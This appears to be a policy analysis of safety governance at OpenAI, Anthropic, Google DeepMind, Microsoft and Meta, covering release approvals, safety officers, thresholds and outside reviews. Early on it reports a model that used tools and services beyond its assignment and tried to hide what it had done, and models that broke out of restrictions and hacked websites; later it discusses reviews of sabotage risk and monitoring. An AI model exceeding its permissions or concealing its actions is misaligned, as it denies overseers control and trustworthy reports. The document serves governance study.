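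Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company's own researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking anyone, and tried to hide what it had or had not done. OpenAI could have announced the model the next day at DevDay, its developer conference. According to Ray, Jain told reporters that the company wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. That standard is sensible because a model that takes unauthorised actions can do so on OpenAI's own computers before any customer has access.

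The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, called the decision a cancellation, while the Associated Press called it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

Jain explained the decision to the press, but none of these reports names the person who made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, it would have been Altman or someone he had designated, though the Safety and Security Committee could also have halted the release. Jain may have recommended stopping and persuaded Glaese and Chen, or Altman may have decided first and asked her to explain.

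It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group had to consider the matter. Deception is not one of the three kinds of dangerous ability the framework tracks. However, OpenAI had given the previous Astra a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and models with that rating need safeguards against their own harmful actions. If GPT-6.1 had the same rating, its tendency to exceed its permissions would have been relevant to the group's advice.

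OpenAI held back a nearly finished flagship model while its safety staff reported to a research executive. Whoever made the decision, this is evidence that such a reporting line does not make a stop impossible. The case is less useful for judging how the company would behave under stronger pressure to launch a model, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so customers already had something new to buy. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) noted that the company was also facing criticism over models that had broken out of their restrictions and hacked commercial and government websites.

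The model's faults would also have annoyed customers. A business that lets an agent work in its accounts wants to know what the agent did there, and will soon stop paying for one that lies about it. In this case, the company's commercial interests aligned with safety. A head of safety needs more independence when a model pleases its users and most of the danger falls on other people, because her superiors then have a commercial reason to go ahead.

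### Dismissals and a resignation

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. According to the Chinese technology site ifanr, OpenAI said it had ended its relationship with them for breaking its rules on access to sensitive information, and that an investigation had confirmed the breach. Achiam, the former chief futurist, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but argued that whether such a drastic step was justified depended partly on the kind of information involved.

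A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks a model's design, but it could use the same rule against a researcher who shared an alarming test result with the wrong colleague. The two cases look alike from outside, so staff may decide that keeping quiet is safer. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing secrets by having a director from the Safety and Security Committee review dismissals of safety staff.

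Robinson's essay appeared on October 3. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals. Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. On September 10, he was still advertising for an editor to join his team.

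Robinson's main complaint was about iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Trial and error works well when each error is small enough to recover from, but it would be a poor way to run a nuclear reactor, and he thought AI was becoming more like a reactor than like ordinary software.

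*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the staffer's view that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI developers to copy nuclear plants, which rely on slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if one tired team builds all three in the same rushed week, a single misunderstanding may defeat every layer, and the rate could be closer to one in 100.

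Robinson wrote that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft in the air or preventing reactor meltdowns. He also wanted developers to find reliable ways to make models act safely when nobody is watching, and to do so before building much more capable models. He argued that staff who were constantly rushing rarely had time to consider large changes, so the pressure for such changes would have to come from outside.

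The critics object to the reporting line, but the person who led the drafting of OpenAI's release rules thought the deeper problem was the culture in which people applied them. If he is right, moving Jain's post elsewhere in the organisation would achieve little by itself, since she would still have to review each model in the time the launch schedule allowed. But executives set that schedule, and a head of safety with the power to postpone a launch could give her staff the time that Robinson said they lacked. Over several launches, that might also change the culture.

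His evidence comes largely from his own experience, and OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra only five days before the essay appeared. According to ifanr, some more hostile online commenters wanted people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Those disclosures might help readers judge his motives, but they wouldn't show whether a training run continued for two and a half hours after an alarm.

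OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Those measures address the break-in and the late stop more directly than they do the pace of launches. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Someone has to judge when a model is nearing that limit, and the staff who measure its abilities report to executives whose job includes increasing those abilities.

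## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has included a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in its safety framework since the first version in September 2023. The RSO must approve decisions about developing and releasing models, whereas OpenAI's frontier safety framework gives its head of safety no veto. The RSO also handles complaints that Anthropic has broken its own rules, so the post combines part of a chief safety officer's job with part of a chief compliance officer's.

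Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and the company still listed it as current on December 2. The policy sets thresholds for four dangers: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It has no threshold for hacking. Mowshowitz called this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 safety report. OpenAI's Astra received its Critical rating for hacking, but an Anthropic model with the same skill would not cross a threshold for that reason alone.

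### What the officer and the chief executive decide

The RSO proposes changes to the policy, approves "relevant" decisions on development and release, and checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy. The officer must also make sure the work gets enough resources, deal with reports of breaches, and interpret unclear wording in the policy. Interpreting the policy gives the officer considerable power because Anthropic deliberately leaves open which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

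Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and the riskiest ones it uses internally. The company's specialists write a draft, and colleagues look for gaps and weak arguments. The draft and the criticism then go to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Together they decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or release models.

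Anthropic does not explain what happens if Amodei and the RSO disagree. If the report needs both approvals, as the wording suggests, the RSO can block it even if Amodei approves it. However, the policy describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff" and does not specify who appoints the officer, whom the officer reports to or who can dismiss them. Unless Anthropic has stronger rules elsewhere, Amodei could presumably end a disagreement by choosing another RSO.

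New models often arrive between Risk Reports. When Anthropic releases one that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model it uses only internally, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Staff may therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders learn of the risks.

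### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

After approving a Risk Report, Amodei and the RSO send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Both bodies usually hear about a decision after the two executives have made it.

As an exception, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report if a major reason for going ahead with a dangerous model is that competitors' models already pose much the same danger. This is a stronger check than OpenAI has for a similar situation, since OpenAI's framework lets management lower safeguards in response to a rival without the board's approval. But the check depends on Amodei and the RSO first recognising that they are relying on this argument.

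The trust's other powers mostly concern information. Anthropic must brief it regularly and consult it before the board approves changes to the policy. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not asked for a review of the August report.

The LTBT's greatest power is that it can generally elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as independent and financially disinterested. The directors they elect could replace Amodei, but that would be a slow way to stop an imminent launch. OpenAI's board committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

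After the share sale, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he thought looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

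### How the policy changed

In 2023, the RSO could cite a firm rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. By 2025, the policy also allowed temporary measures that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level while the company finished the required safeguards.

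In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy separated what Anthropic planned to do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promised to meet the higher standard alone. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

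That argument is somewhat persuasive, but the change weakened the RSO's position. Under the old policy, an officer could say that the safeguards weren't ready and work had to stop. Now the officer must persuade Amodei that the risks outweigh the benefits, and Amodei can answer that stopping would only help less careful companies.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies to the more likely case in which several companies have similarly capable models but uneven safeguards. In April, version 3.1 of the policy clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause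 in other circumstances.

### An officer who also leads research

Two co-founders have held the post. The first was Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024, when Anthropic was also looking for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work between teams. The current policy does not name the RSO.

Few people fully understand Anthropic's products, so it helps to have a senior scientist in the role. A senior scientist can see when a test is too easy or a safeguard will not work, while a compliance specialist might have to take the researchers' word for it. Amodei would also find it harder to ignore or dismiss a co-founder than an ordinary employee.

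The conflict of interest is worst when the danger is AI research moving too fast. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. An RSO who is also chief science officer has to speed up research and then judge whether it has become dangerously fast, and deciding that it has would complicate their own research plans.

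Joint approval is meant to add a second judgement to the chief executive's. It adds less if both people founded the company, share in its voting control and want the same research to succeed. Anthropic could appoint an RSO who has no other job, as the US health department advises for compliance officers, and still have its chief science officer comment in writing on every Risk Report. The RSO could then draw on the chief science officer's expertise without having competing duties.

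### How staff report a breach

Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names, and they can choose who receives the report. The options include the RSO and must also include an executive outside the RSO's reporting line. If the complaint concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. That could help a junior engineer who notices a missing test but does not know whether the policy required it.

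The company must investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document what it found. The board receives a quarterly update that also covers reports the company could not confirm, so directors should still hear about a complaint the RSO rejected. If Anthropic confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

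Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation if they make reports. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, in ways that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Promises against retaliation are hard to enforce when a manager can give another plausible reason for a dismissal, such as a reorganisation.

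Staff can only report problems they know about. Until July, everyone with regular clearance could read the complete Risk Report. Anthropic now has to share the full text with at least 200 employees and gives other regular-clearance staff a lightly redacted version. It said some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. A serious omission would still be hard to hide from 200 readers, though Anthropic chooses who they are.

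### The breaches Anthropic has disclosed

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four lapses from its first year under the policy. It had completed a set of tests three days late. It had changed the tasks in a test of model autonomy without updating the policy, though one reading of the policy required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in writing or keeping the best of several attempts. In one subject, the company had not designed the tests to give the required warning while models were still well short of the danger level.

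Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The third was potentially the most serious, because a test that underestimates a model falsely reassures everyone who relies on the result.

The company responded partly by loosening the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. It justified the longer interval on the reasonable grounds that rushed testing produces poor results. But the RSO both enforces the policy and proposes changes to it, so an officer can respond to a breach by proposing a rule that the company would not have broken.

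A much longer failure came to light in August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The company retroactively raised its rating of the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons, though it still considered the risk low.

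Anthropic lists classifiers among the protections it will maintain against those weapons. Its policy also requires an outside compliance review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures and does not assess the results. A reviewer could therefore find full compliance while a classifier was failing to screen what it should. Testing the classifier with forbidden requests would be more likely to reveal the problem.

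### The threshold decision of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for automated research. A company can reach this threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the pace of AI progress to double, or for Anthropic to expect it to double, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

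Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean two years of normal progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, making the effective scale of AI training 3 × 3 = 9 times larger. A company progressing at double speed would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times larger in a single year.

Anthropic had already revised this definition twice in 2026. The July revision excluded cases in which AI speeds up research only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. The exclusion is reasonable if the purpose is to detect runaway acceleration. But the new wording took effect on July 8, a week before the date for which Anthropic would assess its models in the August Risk Report, and the RSO helps propose and apply such changes.

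*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the share filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it admitted that this had already occurred. On November 9, it published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Both statements can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's future research.

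Anthropic did not name the person who made the determination. The RSO and Amodei are the most likely candidates, because under the policy the RSO interprets the thresholds and the two have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board or the LTBT may also have taken part. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of a major safety decision from a document written for prospective investors.

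Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. It plans to finish ambitious research projects on security, keep records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It will also examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. It aims to have its own testers get around its safeguards better than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find flaws. Risk Reports must describe progress on all this and go to an outside reviewer.

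Some of that work had begun before the determination, and Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed its testing goal on October 6, nearly three months early, after building an automated system to attack its safeguards. However, this goal was narrower than the one in the policy. It covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and it required the testers only to match the bug bounty's results. On November 10, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

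### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had doubted Anthropic's evidence for months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing.

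The next review dealt with sabotage by models with harmful goals. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used the internal version of the August report. In October, their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded, based on examples missing from the public version. If they were right, the risk could rise as models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

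METR then examined the pace of research, with access to the private report and extensive unpublished data. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. But the private report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

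METR calculated from figures in the private report that one early indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a year at that speed would multiply the effective scale of training by about 76 (9 to the power 1.97), compared with 81 at the threshold. "Less than two" was correct, but it could have led people who read only the public report to imagine a comfortable margin. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

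In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The disagreement was therefore more about how much uncertainty Anthropic should have acknowledged to its readers than about the danger in July.

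METR got the figure of 1.97 by reworking numbers that the RSO and Amodei would have had when they approved the report, not by uncovering a secret kept by Anthropic's staff. METR had no stake in whether the result was above or below two. An internal officer with the same independence could have made the same calculation in August and insisted on clearer wording.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's broader assessment, which covered progress up to October. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Given that range, Anthropic could be anywhere from well short of a doubling to far beyond one.

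Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions could serve both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests, since a rival might copy whatever was making the research faster. But the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and five days later Anthropic based its threshold decision on its expectations for such models.

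Anthropic's control over what these reviews could publish also varied. In October, it could have vetoed publication, but it did not ask for any redactions. In November, it could remove unpublished information, but METR could tell readers about the removals and whether they affected the findings. The policy gives formal outside reviewers still more freedom, letting them publish anything except confidential information.

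It is unclear when Anthropic must use those formal terms. They are required if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic judged that it had reached the threshold based on a forecast of its overall progress, but it does not think its newest released model has crossed it. The RSO could read the rule narrowly and conclude that no current model triggers a formal review. That reading would fit poorly with the company's plan for outside review once it met the threshold, and the LTBT could demand a review anyway.

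On November 30, Anthropic went further than its policy required. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay in which he wrote that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Since February, Anthropic's policy has relied more on willingness. The pause does not by itself prevent the company from using new models in its own research, where the danger behind this threshold arises.

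## Review councils at Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft release far too many AI products for one safety officer to examine, so both rely on specialist offices and management committees. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has two safety councils, but its current rules do not name the body that approves a model. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, but leaves the final decision on its most capable models to executives it does not name.

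A committee in a large company can review only the projects submitted to it. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board.

### Google DeepMind's two councils

The Responsibility and Safety Council is Google DeepMind's long-standing internal review group. In early 2026, the lab's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. The council checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's published AI principles and advises the teams whose work has the greatest impact.

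According to Google DeepMind (2025), the council also reviews ethics and safety assessments and helps put safeguards in place. These two tasks could conflict, because people who helped design a safeguard may be slow to see its flaws.

The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from future systems. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory and its chief AGI scientist, leads it. In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that the council analyses these risks, recommends safety measures and works closely with the other council.

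Like the co-founders who have served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the councils' leaders have influence but also competing duties. Ibrahim runs Google DeepMind's operations, and Legg is one of its leading scientists. Google's management can presumably replace them.

Google used to publish more about when a model would come before the councils. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required staff to write a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, a warning that it might soon be capable of severe harm. The plan could include halting the release or further development, and it needed approval from "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the two councils and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviewed how the company was applying the framework.

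Even then, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* named the councils only as examples of bodies that might approve a plan. Its September 2025 version removed their names and gave the decision to "the appropriate governance function".

The same revision made more decisions subject to review. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that Google would now review safety cases before large internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research, as well as before external launches. The revision also made it harder to tell who carried out the reviews.

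### Which body approves a model

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has applied since April and was still the latest version the company listed in late July. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level when it could cause severe harm. Some dangers also have a lower Tracked Capability Level, for models that could cause significant harm.

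If a model reaches either level, staff add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. At a critical level, they must also write a safety case. Google cannot then release the model until the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The same rule covers risky internal uses, such as building Google's own security systems, if the model has reached a level for automated research or for evading oversight.

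On paper, Google's arrangement is stronger than OpenAI's, in which the chief executive can act before the Safety Advisory Group gives its opinion. For most dangers, however, Google's approver may consider the argument that one more release adds little risk because competitors' models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. Anthropic requires its board and its trust to approve a decision that rests mainly on this argument, while Google leaves it to the same unnamed function.

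That function is probably the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) says "approves model releases". Applications built on the models go through separate reviews. But the framework does not mention the forum, so a council may instead decide on the most dangerous models while the forum handles the rest.

Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. It makes recommendations to management and the board about the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Although it includes directors, it works more like an advisory board than a board committee, and Google does not describe it as having any power over launches.

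Frontier Risk's analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the new lower thresholds and stronger security but called the framework's governance section thin. The three-sentence section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures", but does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

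Google publishes some of its reasoning. For Gemini 3, it released a report on how it had tested the model against its thresholds and why it considered the model safe enough to release, so readers can look for weak arguments. But they cannot learn from Google's framework or its account of the forum who the forum's members are, whether any of them objected, how often, if ever, the forum refuses a model, or who could overrule a refusal.

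Google could name the approving body and publish the number of models it had delayed without revealing what any member said. A company may have good reasons to keep other details private. Members might speak less freely if they expected their objections to be published, and a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it.

### Moving the responsibility team

*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced leadership changes at Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026. Demis Hassabis became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory, according to *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expected the changes to speed up the company's work on AI.

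Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google would move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from the laboratory to global affairs in early September, bringing it closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentioned fears that the team would lose access.

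OpenAI had done nearly the opposite in July, when it put its safety teams under a research executive. Google's move has one advantage over OpenAI's, since a global affairs manager is not responsible for finishing the next model.

But global affairs staff try to persuade governments that Google is trustworthy, and an alarming test result makes that harder. The US health department advises against having compliance officers report to the legal department, and reporting to a lobbying department raises a similar concern. The team would also lose some of the benefits of working beside researchers.

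Google could reduce the second problem by guaranteeing the team access to unreleased models and raw test results. The first is harder to fix while the team's pay and promotions depend on people whose job is to present the company well. The move may also affect the Responsibility and Safety Council, because King, one of its chairs, held the laboratory's responsibility post. It is unclear from these accounts whether she moved too.

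### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Natasha Crampton is Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, she wrote that the company had restructured its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for building and using AI, to respond faster as the technology changed.

Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, part of an international reporting scheme, distinguishes restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses of AI. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI defines the restricted uses, which usually come with specific limits on development or deployment, and updates the list periodically.

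Sensitive uses get extra scrutiny case by case. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page, describes a simple trigger that helps product teams and customer-facing staff recognise these cases. The project may then need more guidance, a higher-level decision or extra controls before it can go ahead. For example, if a customer wants software that ranks job applicants, a salesperson who sees that it could unfairly shut people out of work can refer the project before anyone signs a contract.

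A fairly small office can cover a huge company by concentrating on the cases that staff refer. But the people best placed to refer a case may lose a sale by doing so. If the salesperson describes the ranking software as a tool for sorting documents, the office may never look at it.

### How Microsoft approves a frontier model

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2026, is separate from the OpenAI document of the same name. It covers five dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, highly autonomous models, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

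Microsoft first tests a model on benchmarks for general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs them during initial training, when that training ends, after further training and before deployment, then repeats them at least every six months. A model that does well enough gets a deeper assessment, which includes adversarial testing and efforts to get its best performance. Assessors rate each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical.

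Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards. If the rating is high or critical, staff must add protections and test the model again until the rating falls. If they cannot reduce a risk enough, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment. This commitment is firmer than the "may consider" wording common in other companies' frameworks. However, Microsoft has not yet set risk levels for loss of control or manipulation, so it is unclear what would trigger a pause for those dangers.

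The results go to the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, with a recommendation on deployment. The people making the recommendation must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use the model securely. The executives make the final decision and must also judge whether those people made an honest attempt to discover what the model could do.

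Microsoft does not specify who writes the recommendation or whether a delegate can come from the product team. If the executive who wants to launch the model also receives the recommendation, the review adds little. Internal audit and the board oversee the process, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

The framework gives Crampton's post only one specific duty, to review changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them. It does not give the chief responsible AI officer a veto over releases, specify a reporting line or provide protection from dismissal. Crampton may have more influence in practice, for example as one of the delegates, but the 2026 revision still does not define her role in a launch.

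### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft also builds products on OpenAI's models. In 2021, before any law required it, the two companies established a review process for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in 2023 that they had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. The reviewers also looked for previously unidentified abilities. According to Microsoft, GPT-4 was among the models reviewed.

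The dispute is about what happened before GPT-4's official release in 2023. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had publicly tested a Bing chatbot called "Sidney" in November 2022, and that users had already run into problems. After the wider launch in February 2023, the chatbot behaved so oddly in long conversations that Microsoft limited them to five turns. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* credits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with drawing attention to the earlier test.

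In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to their account, as summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft bypassed the joint board and gave Bing users in India access to GPT-4 without telling them. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

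OpenAI also warned Microsoft more generally about the risks of adding a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 to Bing, according to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

OpenAI's directors appear to have known little about the test in India. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, Altman had a chance to tell them about it but did not. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. The directors also reportedly received wrong information about which GPT-4 features the joint board had approved. They could have checked this by asking for the joint board's written decisions, if it kept any.

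Microsoft said in 2023 that the joint board had reviewed GPT-4. That statement and the New Yorker account could both be true if the board did the review after the test in India. In that case, the board could still have improved the later launch, but it could not have protected the people who had already used the chatbot.

### Finding a launch that nobody reported

The agreed thresholds had no effect until somebody submitted a model for review. If OpenAI advised against the test, someone there knew about the plan and could have told both the joint board and OpenAI's directors, so the joint board's problem may not have been simple ignorance. The joint board also depended on two companies that could not give orders to each other's staff.

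A company can make an unapproved launch harder by setting up its release software to block a model's public launch until the committee's approval is recorded. Google already handles many application reviews through its launch infrastructure. Someone could still get around such a check, but they would have to change the software, which would leave a trace.

Reviewers can also look for launches themselves. If a company's computers show 40 models answering requests from the public but the committee's records show only 38 approvals, somebody has to explain the other two. This comparison works only if reviewers get the list of running models from the computer systems, not from the product teams. Customer complaints are another source of information about launches. In India, users had problems with the chatbot about three months before the press took much notice.

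The rules must also be clear about small tests. Google's framework lets the governance function exempt a limited release, such as one to a few trusted testers, from the usual capability assessment. A test on members of the public without their knowledge does not seem to qualify.

Microsoft's current framework might not cover a repeat of the test in India. It mainly governs Microsoft's own models, and it covers another developer's model if Microsoft retrains that model with more than a third of the computation used to create it. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, it assumes 10²⁵ calculations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. An OpenAI model that Microsoft put into Bing with little retraining would therefore probably fall under Microsoft's general AI review instead.

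That general review is changing as Microsoft sells more agents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes giving each agent an identity, controlling which tools it can use and monitoring its actions. The resulting records could also help reviewers find an agent that nobody submitted for approval. Reviewers would then need the authority to switch it off while they examined it, because a product team that had already skipped one review might not stop when asked.

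## Meta's privacy committee and compliance officers under its FTC order

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cannot remove the company's privacy compliance officers on his own. Meta agreed to this protection in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The release rules that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish do not give their safety officers the same protection. Meta reviews the wider dangers of its AI models through a separate process.

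In 2012, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, agreed to an FTC order that barred it from misleading users about privacy. News reports in 2018 revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data from millions of users through a personality quiz. The FTC investigated and accused Facebook of breaking the order, partly by misrepresenting how much control users had over their data. In July 2019, the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) contains those terms and took effect in April 2020.

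### Who can appoint and remove the officers

The order requires the board to have an independent privacy committee. Its members cannot be executives or employees, and they must know enough to understand privacy policies and compliance programmes. The board can appoint or remove members only on the recommendation of a separate nominating committee, which is also made up of independent directors.

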